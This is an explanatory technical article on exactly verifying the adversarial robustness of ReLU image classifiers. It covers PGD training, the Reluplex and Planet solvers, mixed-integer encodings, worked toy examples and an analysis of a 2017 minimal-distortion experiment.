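# Exact verification of adversarially trained neural networks

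## What exact verification adds to testing by attack

An image classifier can label a picture correctly but mislabel it after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, a defense against such examples, an attack program keeps altering the training images while the network learns to label the altered images correctly. Developers then usually test the trained network by attacking it again and counting the images on which the attack fails. But a better attack might succeed on some of those images.

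Exact verification settles whether a successful attack exists for a given image. A solver receives the network's weights, the image and a limit on how far the pixels may change. It returns either a proof that no change within the limit alters the label, or a change that does. The method is slow, and when researchers first applied it to adversarially trained networks in 2017, the networks were tiny. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on an annual contest between solvers.

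### Networks, margins and boxes

Most of this work concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies the function max(0, z) to the result z. A positive z goes through unchanged (the unit is "on") and a negative z becomes 0 (the unit is "off"). The last layer omits the max function and produces one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, fit the same description because a fully connected layer can reproduce any convolutional one, as Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*.

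The margin is the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The network's prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

The attacker may change each input value by at most ε, the perturbation radius. MNIST, for example, is a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 gray pixels each, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to 0.1, independently of the others. The allowed images form a 784-dimensional box, centered on the original image and trimmed wherever a pixel would leave the range from 0 to 1. The network is robust on that image if the margin is positive everywhere in the box, so robustness depends only on the smallest margin in the box.

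### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how badly the network does on an image x with label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in the box of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

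Here δ is the change to the image. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, while the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. If the trainer could drive the inner maximum close to zero on every image, no allowed change would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

The inner maximum takes a lot of computation to find exactly, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the box. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the box and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then moves every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the box, and repeats. The final loss comes from an allowed image, so it can fall short of the true maximum but never exceed it. PGD training therefore reduces a loss that may underestimate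 the network's worst case.

Evidence on the size of the underestimate comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart, yet the losses at those peaks were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but conceded that their runs could not exclude isolated peaks with a much higher loss. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best MNIST network kept more than 89 percent accuracy and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46 percent.

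### Bounds from above and from below

Those percentages are PGD accuracies or similar measures, meaning the share of test images on which an attack finds no misclassification. The more important quantity is exact robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every change in the box. Suppose PGD breaks 10 images out of 100. Anyone can confirm those 10 failures by running the network on the altered images. But failing to break the other 90 doesn't prove that the network is robust on them, so from this test alone, exact robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 90 percent.

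A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a verifier proves 80 of the 100 images robust, exact robust accuracy is at least 80 percent. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) places the true value in an interval, with verified accuracy at the bottom and accuracy under attack at the top.

The width of the interval depends a good deal on the verifier. An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every output the network can produce and some it cannot. If the relaxation contains no misclassification, neither does the network. If it contains one, that misclassification may be an artifact of the relaxation, and the verifier has to leave the image undecided. Maleki and Adibi report on an MNIST network whose robust accuracy could be no higher than 48 percent. A slow relaxation certified 22 percent of the inputs. Running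 a fast relaxation first, and the slow one only on the remaining inputs, raised the figure to 36 percent and cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72. The true robust accuracy could still lie anywhere from 36 to 48 percent.

A complete verifier analyzes the network itself and, given enough time, returns a proof or a counterexample for every image, so the two bounds become equal. Early complete verifiers were either SMT solvers such as Reluplex, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, or mixed-integer programs, which give each undecided ReLU an on/off variable.

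A complete verifier is sure to settle every image only if it has enough time, and in practice time is limited. In the 2026 competition every instance had a time limit, and the limits in one benchmark could total at most six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 instances. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. In practice, then, a complete verifier yields verified accuracy, which is the share of images proved robust within the time limit, along with a list of counterexamples and a set of unresolved images. Xiao and colleagues warn that a network can have high exact robust accuracy and low verified accuracy merely because the solver is slow on it. A longer time limit can reduce the number of images a complete verifier leaves unresolved, but it doesn't help with an image on which a fixed relaxation is too loose.

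### Accuracy at a radius, or distance to the nearest mistake

A researcher can also measure the minimum adversarial distortion of a single image, which is the distance to its nearest misclassified neighbor, rather than fix ε and count images. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that a solver for a fixed radius can also find this distance by binary search. The distance is greater than the radius if the solver proves that there is no misclassified neighbor within it, and at most the radius if the solver finds one. Each query halves the remaining range, so nine queries narrow a range of 0.5 to less than 0.001.

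When an attack finds an adversarial example, its distance from the original input is only an upper bound on the minimum distortion, because a closer example may exist.

The distances contain more information than the accuracy, because they determine it at every radius. Exact robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that are correctly labeled and have a minimum distortion greater than ε. However, a higher mean distance does not guarantee higher robust accuracy. If one network has distances of 0.11 and 0.11 on two correctly labeled images, and another has 0.05 and 0.40, the second has about twice the mean distance but half the robust accuracy at ε = 0.1.

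### The question open in 2017

By the time PGD training appeared, researchers had good reason to distrust defenses that had only survived attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten of the schemes they examined for detecting adversarial examples. The next year, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven worked mainly by corrupting the gradient that attacks follow. Some of these defenses included steps with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Adversarial examples still existed, but the attacks could not find them. With repaired gradients, Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven defenses completely and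 the other partly.

PGD training was one of the nine defenses. On CIFAR-10, it kept 47 percent accuracy under attacks with a radius of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it spoiled gradients. But the evidence for it was still only that attacks had failed, which was also true of the broken defenses when they were new. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to refute a defense, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can work.

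Networks trained against a weak, single-gradient-step attack had turned out to be vulnerable to stronger ones. So Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, listed it as an open question whether training against PGD made a network more robust to all attacks or only to those known at the time. Training might have pushed the misclassified images out of the box of allowed perturbations, or it might have reshaped the loss so that PGD no longer climbed toward them. PGD accuracy rises in both cases, and only the exact smallest margin distinguishes the two.

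Attack results have not become easier to trust with experience. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses whose inventors had already tested them with tailored attacks. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*.

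### Why exact answers cost so much

If every ReLU in a network were fixed on or off, the network would be a linear function, and linear programming would find the smallest margin quickly. Verification is harder because some units switch inside the box. A ReLU is stable on a given image if it stays on, or stays off, for every allowed change, and unstable otherwise. Verifiers look for stable units by computing lower and upper bounds on the unit's input z over the box. If both bounds are positive, the verifier replaces the unit with z, and if both are negative, with 0. It has to consider two cases only when the bounds straddle zero.

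Each additional unstable unit can double the number of cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 combinations, and fifty give up to about 1.1 quadrillion. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 that are all unstable. The number of unstable units also changes from image to image, and it can rise but not fall as ε grows, because a larger box lets each unit's input vary more.

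Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued this in *Reluplex*, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) established it in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* after repairing flaws in the proof. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

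*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies proving that no counterexample exists, the complement of finding one, as co-NP-complete. Anyone checking the answer can confirm a counterexample with one pass through the network, but a proof of robustness may have to account for a huge number of cases.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that listing all the linear pieces of the network's function is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows, also under a standard assumption, that some networks stay hard to verify after random noise is added to every weight, so the difficulty does not always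 depend on finely tuned weights. This result does not cover typical trained networks, whose difficulty has to be measured. A verifier that can discard whole groups of cases at once may finish long before the worst-case count suggests.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

margin = 1 − h1 − h2

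The input to check is (0, 0), where both hidden units give 0 and the margin is 1. The box is the square in which x1 and x2 each run from −ε to ε. Both units are unstable because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each take both signs in the square. That leaves four cases, one for each triangle formed by the square's diagonals.

| Part of the square | h1 | h2 | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | 1 − 2·x1 | 1 − 2ε |
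| Top | on | off | 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 − 2ε |
| Bottom | off | on | 1 − x1 + x2 | 1 − 2ε |
| Left | off | off | 1 | 1 |

In the right triangle, x2 cancels out, and the margin is smallest along the whole right edge of the square, where x1 = ε. The top and bottom triangles reach the same value at their right-hand corners, so the smallest margin in the square is exactly 1 − 2ε. It falls to zero at ε = 0.5, which is the minimum adversarial distortion. The network is robust at every smaller radius, and at every larger one some allowed input has a negative margin. A binary search would find a proof at 0.4, where the smallest margin is 0.2, and a counterexample at 0.6, where it is −0.2. It would then narrow the interval around 0.5.

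A crude incomplete verifier that bounds each unit separately does worse. Neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 2ε, so the margin is at least 1 − 4ε, which proves robustness only for radii below 0.25. The network is also robust between 0.25 and 0.5, but this verifier cannot prove it because its bound allows h1 and h2 to reach 2ε at the same time. That is impossible, since h1 reaches 2ε only when x2 = ε and h2 only when x2 = −ε.

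PGD can err in the opposite direction, by missing counterexamples that exist. At ε = 0.6, a run that starts in the right, top or bottom triangle will reach a counterexample. In the left triangle both units are off, so the margin is flat and the gradient is zero. A run that starts there never moves and finds no misclassification. This happens one time in four with a uniformly random start. It happens every time if the attack starts at (0, 0), under the usual software convention that a ReLU has slope zero at zero. Twenty random restarts bring the chance of missing every counterexample below one in a trillion, but calculating that requires knowing that the flat region fills a quarter of the box.

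## Finding the closest adversarial example with an SMT solver

In 2017, researchers used an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver to measure the exact distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. They wanted to learn whether PGD training increases this distance or only makes adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find.

SMT solvers build on SAT solvers, which look for values of true-or-false variables that make a whole formula true. A SAT solver sets one variable, works out which other values that choice forces, sets another, and undoes earlier choices when it reaches a contradiction. Most also turn each contradiction into a new constraint so that they don't repeat the same bad combination. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes an SMT solver as a SAT solver combined with procedures for other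 kinds of constraint, such as linear inequalities over real numbers.

The solver either finds values that satisfy every constraint or reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable. To prove a network robust, a researcher therefore uses the solver to search for an image in the box that the network mislabels. If the constraints are unsatisfiable, the network is robust on that box.

ReLUs make this slow because a general-purpose SMT solver may have to try their on/off combinations one by one. Katz and colleagues tested four such solvers on eight simple problems about two networks with 300 ReLUs each, early prototypes for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding (ACAS Xu). With a four-hour limit, two solvers solved none of the problems, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three almost at once and timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex,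 which Katz and colleagues wrote for this purpose, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight problems had solutions, though, so the comparison tested finding examples, not proving that none exist.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. Simplex keeps a value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds, and the algorithm tries to bring them back in.

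To do this, simplex divides the variables into free ones, which it can change directly, and dependent ones, whose values follow from the free ones through the equations. If a free variable is out of bounds, simplex moves it back. If a dependent variable is out of bounds, simplex first makes it free by swapping it with a free variable that has room to move, a step called a pivot, and then moves it back. A correction may push another variable out of bounds, which simplex then corrects. The search ends when every variable is within its bounds, or when some variable is out of bounds and no free variable can move in a direction that would correct it. In the second case, the constraints have no solution.

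Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, b for the unit's input and f for its output. The equations connect b to the previous layer and f to the next layer, but no equation connects b to f. Simplex can therefore solve the linear part of the problem without enforcing the ReLUs. The solution will often include pairs where f is not equal to max(0, b).

Reluplex then picks a violated pair and repairs it, either by setting f to max(0, b) or by setting b to f. If the variable to be changed is a dependent one, Reluplex pivots first. The repair may push other variables out of bounds, and correcting those may break other pairs, so Reluplex goes back and forth between the two kinds of correction. If every variable is within bounds and every pair agrees, the values are those the network actually computes for some image, and that image is a counterexample.

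Some pairs break repeatedly, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each one. When a pair's count reaches five, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one where b must be at least 0 and one where it must be at most 0. Katz and colleagues chose five by experiment. Splitting guarantees that the search ends, because the problem is linear once every ReLU is fixed on or off. But the solver delays splitting as long as it can, and many ReLUs never need a split.

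### Repairs on the toy network

For example, the hidden units of the two-input network from the previous section have inputs b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2, and the network's margin is 1 − f1 − f2. At ε = 0.4, both x1 and x2 lie between −0.4 and 0.4, so b1 and b2 lie between −0.8 and 0.8, and neither f1 nor f2 can exceed 0.8. A counterexample must have a margin of 0 or less, which means f1 + f2 ≥ 1.

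With all variables at 0, only that last condition fails. Simplex can satisfy it by raising f1 to 0.8 and f2 to 0.2, since no linear constraint relates them to x1 and x2. The solver could then continue as follows.

| Step | x1 | x2 | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | Violated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex solves the linear part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | both |
| Repair the first pair by raising b1 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | second |
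| Repair the second pair by raising b2 to 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | first |

The first repair pushes x1 and x2 to their upper limits, because b1 is their sum. The second repair requires x1 to exceed x2 by 0.2, so x2 has to decrease, which lowers b1 and breaks the first pair again. Lowering f1 to 0.6 would fix the first pair, but f2 would then have to rise to 0.4 to keep the total at 1, which would break the second pair. The repairs can't succeed because the network has no counterexample at this radius.

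Eventually Reluplex splits on the first unit. If the unit is off, f1 is 0 and f2 would have to be at least 1, but it cannot exceed 0.8. If the unit is on, f1 equals x1 + x2, and the solver must also split on the second unit. If the second unit is off, x1 + x2 would have to be at least 1, but it cannot exceed 0.8. If both units are on, f1 + f2 equals 2·x1, which also cannot exceed 0.8. Every case ends in a contradiction, so the network is robust at 0.4.

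At ε = 0.6, two repairs are enough to find a counterexample. Suppose simplex satisfies the condition by setting f1 to 1. Reluplex repairs the first pair by raising b1 to 1, for instance with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4. That makes b2 equal to 0.2, so Reluplex raises f2 to 0.2. Both pairs now agree, and the margin at (0.6, 0.4) is −0.2. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, where PGD would be stuck, but it can move from there because it doesn't follow the gradient.

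### Fixing ReLUs without a split

Even at ε = 0.4, Reluplex could have avoided splitting by tightening bounds. Any counterexample has f1 + f2 ≥ 1, and f2 is at most 0.8, so f1 is at least 0.2. Since f1 is positive, the first ReLU must be on. The same reasoning shows that the second must be on too. With both on, 2·x1 would have to be at least 1, which is impossible because x1 is at most 0.4.

Both units are unstable on this box, but the solver can still fix their phases. It is looking only for counterexamples, so it can use the condition that defines a counterexample to narrow the bounds.

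Real networks are rarely this easy to verify, but bound tightening helps a great deal on them too. On the collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver split on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds fixed all the others. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If eight splits are active and the fifth caused the contradiction, the solver can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once without exploring their other halves.

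These savings shrink as the box grows and more ReLUs become unstable. For one input to a collision-avoidance network, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, in 22 minutes at 0.05, and in about four hours at 0.1. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) put the practical limit at several hundred units. The algorithm is still in use, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on it to verify convolutional networks.

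### Planet, which chooses on or off first

Planet, a solver Ehlers published the same year, instead uses a SAT solver from the start to decide which ReLUs are on and which are off, one at a time. Before each new decision, it solves a linear program to check whether the decisions so far could still lead to a counterexample.

For the ReLUs that are still undecided, the linear program uses a relaxation. If a unit's input b lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, Planet requires its output f to satisfy three inequalities:

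f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of f against b, these inequalities enclose a triangle, and the true ReLU function runs along its two lower sides. On the toy network, l is −2ε and u is 2ε for both units, so each output is at most (b + 2ε)/2. Adding the two gives f1 + f2 ≤ x1 + 2ε, which is at most 3ε. The relaxation alone therefore proves robustness for every radius below one third. Bounding each unit separately proved it only up to 0.25, and the true limit is 0.5. For radii between one third and 0.5, Planet has to go beyond this first relaxation, either by tightening the bounds further or by starting to fix units.

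When the linear program has no solution, Planet records a constraint that rules out the combination of decisions that caused the failure. Often only a few of the decisions are responsible. To find them, Planet allows each decision to be violated at a penalty, then makes the most violated ones strict again, one by one, until the linear program again has no solution. A smaller set of decisions is more useful because it rules out more of the remaining combinations.

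*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) finds that Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, but notes that Planet has no heuristic for reaching a counterexample early, as Reluplex's repairs can. Ehlers tried Planet on a small digit classifier with 95 percent accuracy. In under two minutes, it proved that changing each non-border pixel by up to 8 percent could not turn a particular 3 into a 4. With the limit raised to 12 percent, it had found no answer after four hours. On a separate vehicle-collision problem, he also gave his relaxation to Gurobi as additional constraints, which made Gurobi slightly faster than Planet in most cases.

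### From yes-or-no answers to a distance

Both solvers answer a yes-or-no question about one box. In *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, later retitled *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill (2017) turned such answers into distances by running Reluplex inside a binary search. For each image they chose a target, one particular wrong label, and looked for the nearest image that the network would give that label.

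The search needs an upper limit to start from, and an attack can provide one cheaply. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a changed image x′ that makes the following sum small:

d(x, x′) + c · max(0, the highest score among the other labels − the target's score)

The first term is the distance from the original image x. The second is a penalty that becomes zero once the target has the highest score, and the constant c sets its weight. PGD increases the loss within a fixed box, whereas this attack tries to minimize the distance. Both follow gradients, so they can end up in a local optimum.

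If the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.18, the first query to Reluplex checks whether the target label occurs anywhere within 0.09 of the original image. The search stops once the remaining range is no wider than 0.001, which here takes eight queries. Starting from a closer example reduces the number of queries, each of which takes a lot of computation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues later used a PGD example in a similar way in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, to give a mixed-integer solver a smaller box to search.

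Carlini and colleagues measured distance in two ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, so all images within a given L∞ distance form a box, and Reluplex can represent the box with an upper and a lower bound on each pixel. The L1 distance is the sum of the changes to all pixels, ignoring their signs. That requires absolute values, which Reluplex didn't support, but ReLUs can express them. The larger of two numbers is

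max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

and since |x| is the larger of x and −x,

|x| = ReLU(2x) − x

With x = 3 this gives 6 − 3, and with x = −3 it gives 0 + 3. (The formula for the maximum would also cover max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values, though the experiments did not include any.)

An L1 query on an MNIST image therefore needs one additional ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, more than ten times as many as the tested network contained. Some of these are easy to resolve because a fully black pixel can only get lighter, so the sign of its change is known. The others can add to the cases the solver has to consider. L1 searches also need more steps because the distances are larger. Starting from a distance of 7.5, the search takes 13 queries to reach a precision of 0.001.

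### The 2017 experiment

Carlini and colleagues had to use a tiny network, a fully connected MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs each (72 in all), which reached 97 percent accuracy. They trained a second copy against PGD, following Mądry and colleagues. For each of 10 arbitrarily chosen test images, they searched for the nearest adversarial example for each of the 9 wrong labels, a total of 90 searches per network and distance metric.

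Many searches ran out of time. Under L∞ distance, 35 of the 90 finished on both networks, and these give the cleanest comparison. For the rest, Carlini and colleagues recorded the shortest distance at which Reluplex or the attack had found an example before time ran out.

| Searches | Network | Attack's mean distance | Best mean distance after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 35 that finished on both | Standard | 0.042 | 0.039 (exact) |
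| The 35 that finished on both | PGD-trained | 0.180 | 0.165 (exact) |
| All 90 | Standard | 0.063 | 0.061 (upper bound) |
| All 90 | PGD-trained | 0.219 | 0.203 (upper bound) |

On the 35 shared searches, PGD training multiplied the mean minimum distance by about 4.2. Carlini and colleagues call this an improvement "by an average of 423%", but 423 percent is the ratio of the two means, so the increase is 323 percent. Because the distances are exact to within 0.001, no future attack can overturn this result. Carlini and colleagues knew of no earlier proof that a defense not designed to be provable had increased robustness.

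In 7 of the 35 cases, the closest adversarial example was nearer to the original image on the PGD-trained network than on the network without adversarial training, by 12.8 percent on average. This can happen because adversarial training lowers an average loss, which does not guarantee an improvement on any single image.

### How far the result carries

The 35 searches were not a random sample of the 90, because on the standard network Reluplex finished mainly where the nearest example was close. Its 38 finished searches had a mean distance of 0.038, while the best examples found in the other 52 were about 0.078 away on average. Leaving out the 52 unfinished searches makes the standard network look weaker than it was. With all 90 searches included, the ratio between the two networks' best distances found is about 3.3 instead of 4.2.

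The 3.3 is only an estimate, because the unfinished searches give upper bounds on the distances. But the published figures allow a firm lower limit. On the PGD-trained network, 81 searches finished, with a mean of 0.193. Even if the true distance in the other 9 were zero, the mean over all 90 would be about 0.174. On the standard network, the true mean over all 90 cannot exceed 0.061. So PGD training multiplied the mean distance by at least 2.8 on these images and targets, although the selection inflated the size of the effect.

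The experiment is largely inconclusive under L1 distance. The best distances found over all 90 searches averaged 7.5 on the standard network and 8.1 on the PGD-trained one, so there is no sign of a gain like the one under L∞. PGD training had defended only against changes bounded in L∞ distance, and a network can resist many small changes while remaining vulnerable to a few large ones. But only 6 of the 90 searches on the standard network finished, so its true L1 distances could be much shorter than 7.5 on average.

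A more basic limitation is that these are distances to chosen labels. An attacker who will accept any wrong label needs only the smallest of an image's nine distances, which is its minimum adversarial distortion. The mean over all targets overstates this minimum. Neither the minimum nor the exact robust accuracy at any radius can be calculated from the published means. The 35 comparisons also come from at most 10 images, so one atypical image can affect as many as nine results.

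Bounds computed on far larger networks suggest that the gain was not peculiar to a 72-ReLU network. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a fast incomplete verifier to compute guaranteed lower bounds on the distance for MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer. For a three-layer network trained against PGD, the lower bound averaged 0.173 for randomly chosen target labels. On an undefended network of the same shape, the Carlini-Wagner attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.148. The exact mean distance was therefore at least 0.173 on the first network and at most 0.148 on the second. Each mean covers 100 test images and skips those its own network mislabels, so the two sets may not match perfectly. Even so, the comparison covers more images and doesn't depend on which searches finish. It does not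 show how large the gain was, because the lower bound may be far below the true distance.

### How close the attack came

The exact distances also show how close the attack came to the optimum. On the 35 shared searches, they were shorter than the Carlini-Wagner distances by an average of 12.3 percent on the standard network and 11.2 percent on the PGD-trained one. Carlini and colleagues conclude from this that PGD training did not overfit, meaning that the network's resistance is not limited to the attack used in training. The gap was slightly smaller on the PGD-trained network, whereas it should have been larger if PGD training had mainly made the gradients less useful to an attack.

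This is reasonable, but equal gaps are weak evidence on their own, because a defense that left the network unchanged would produce them too. The increase in the exact distances is stronger evidence against overfitting, and it would count even if the attack had performed very badly. The equal gaps also suggest that the attack still approximated those distances reasonably well after training, at least on average.

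Weng and colleagues obtained similar gaps when they ran Reluplex on 100 images with standard MNIST networks of 20 units per layer. The attack's mean distance was 4 to 19 percent above the exact mean, depending on the network and the choice of target label. The slowest setting took 12.6 hours per image. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the results support the attack's general accuracy but not the claim that it remains as accurate on PGD-trained networks.

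The attack also did much worse than average on some images. For one image of a 9, on the PGD-trained network, the exact distances were 21 to 47 percent shorter than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues found that in the most extreme cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction for most target labels and then settled in a worse local minimum. As a result, when the attack did badly on one target label for an image, it often did badly on several others. When the researchers moved the starting point a small step toward the true nearest example, gradient descent reached that example much more often.

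Such a miss can change the result of a test at a fixed radius. If the attack's best example is 0.20 away and the true nearest one is 40 percent closer, at 0.12, a test that relies on the attack will wrongly count the image as robust at every radius from 0.12 up to 0.20. An average gap of 12 percent could cause few or many such errors, depending on how many images have their nearest adversarial example just inside the chosen radius.

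The 12 percent gap was for the Carlini-Wagner attack, not PGD. Weng and colleagues found that Carlini-Wagner usually reached shorter L∞ distances than PGD, so PGD's gap may well have been wider. The experiment used PGD-trained networks but did not measure how far the PGD attack's distances were from the exact minimum.

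## Turning robustness into a mixed-integer program

Reluplex and Planet are specialized solvers for neural networks. Tjeng and colleagues instead translated the robustness question into a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of problem commercial optimizers could already solve.

A linear program minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. In network verification these are binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. MILPs are NP-hard in general, but the solvers have improved over decades of work. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites measurements showing that solvers became a thousand to a million times faster between the early 2000s and today, through the combined effect of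 better algorithms and hardware.

Such a solver relies on a search called branch and bound. It first lets every binary variable take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The minimum of this relaxation is never above the true minimum. If the solution gives a binary variable a fractional value such as 0.75, the solver splits the problem into two cases, with the variable fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and solves a linear program for each. In verification, it can drop a case as soon as the minimum margin in that case's linear program is positive. It splits the remaining cases again. The search is fast only if there are few binary variables or the relaxation is tight enough to eliminate most cases early.

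### Encoding one ReLU

Let x be the input of a single ReLU (here a number inside the network, not an image) and y = max(x, 0) its output. Suppose x lies between l and u for every image in the box. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and Tjeng and colleagues describe it with a binary variable a and four inequalities:

y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

y ≥ x

y ≤ u·a

y ≥ 0

If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. The second then requires x ≤ 0, which means the unit is off. The first becomes y ≤ x − l, which holds anyway because x is never below l.

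If a = 1, the first inequality becomes y ≤ x, which together with the second makes y equal to x. The fourth then requires x ≥ 0, so the unit is on. The third becomes y ≤ u, which again holds anyway.

A stable unit needs none of this, so only unstable units add binary variables.

When the solver relaxes a to any value between 0 and 1, two upper limits on y remain. The limit u·a rises as a grows, while x − l(1 − a) falls, because l is negative. The largest possible y is where the two limits meet, at a = (x − l)/(u − l), which gives

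y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l)

This is the sloping upper side of Planet's triangle, and y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 are the two lower sides. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof along these lines. Given the same l and u, the MILP solver therefore starts from the same relaxation as Planet.

The triangle shrinks as l and u approach the true range of x. The encoding also uses l and u separately, which can make the relaxation tighter. Several earlier MILP verifiers replaced both with a single constant M, the larger of −l and u. For a unit with l = −0.1 and u = 1, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.09 when the input is 0. With M = 1 on both sides, the relaxation allows up to 0.5.

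### Encoding the whole question

The rest of the network is already linear. Each weighted sum is an equation, and the box gives every pixel a lower and an upper limit. Carlini and colleagues had run a separate series of Reluplex queries for each wrong label. Tjeng and colleagues cover all wrong labels at once by adding a variable for the highest score among them, with one binary variable per label to select that score. As in the SMT approach, the solver then looks for a counterexample, in this case an image in the box whose highest wrong score exceeds the true label's score.

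The same constraints can yield the minimum adversarial distortion without an outer binary search. The radius becomes a variable that must be at least as large as the change in each pixel in either direction, and the solver minimizes it subject to the image being misclassified.

L1 distance is also easier to handle in the MILP than in Reluplex, which needed an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. The MILP gives each pixel a continuous variable d that must be at least the pixel's change and at least minus that change. The solver minimizes the sum of these variables, so each d ends up equal to the absolute value of the change, and the distance needs no binary variables. L2 (straight-line) distance makes the objective quadratic, so the solver must be able to handle that.

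### Computing the bounds

The encoding requires values of l and u for every unit, which the verifier computes before the main search in a stage called presolve.

Interval arithmetic is the fast way to compute these bounds. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight, and it does the reverse for the lower bound. The results are exact in the first layer, since the pixels vary independently. They are usually too loose in later layers, because several units depend on the same pixels and cannot all reach their extremes together. The errors accumulate, and *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) finds that the bounds typically grow exponentially with depth.

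Linear programming gives tighter bounds. The verifier minimizes and maximizes each unit's input, subject to the relaxed constraints of all the layers before it, so it accounts for some of the dependence between units. But this requires solving two linear programs per unit, and according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), the computation scales badly with the size and depth of the network.

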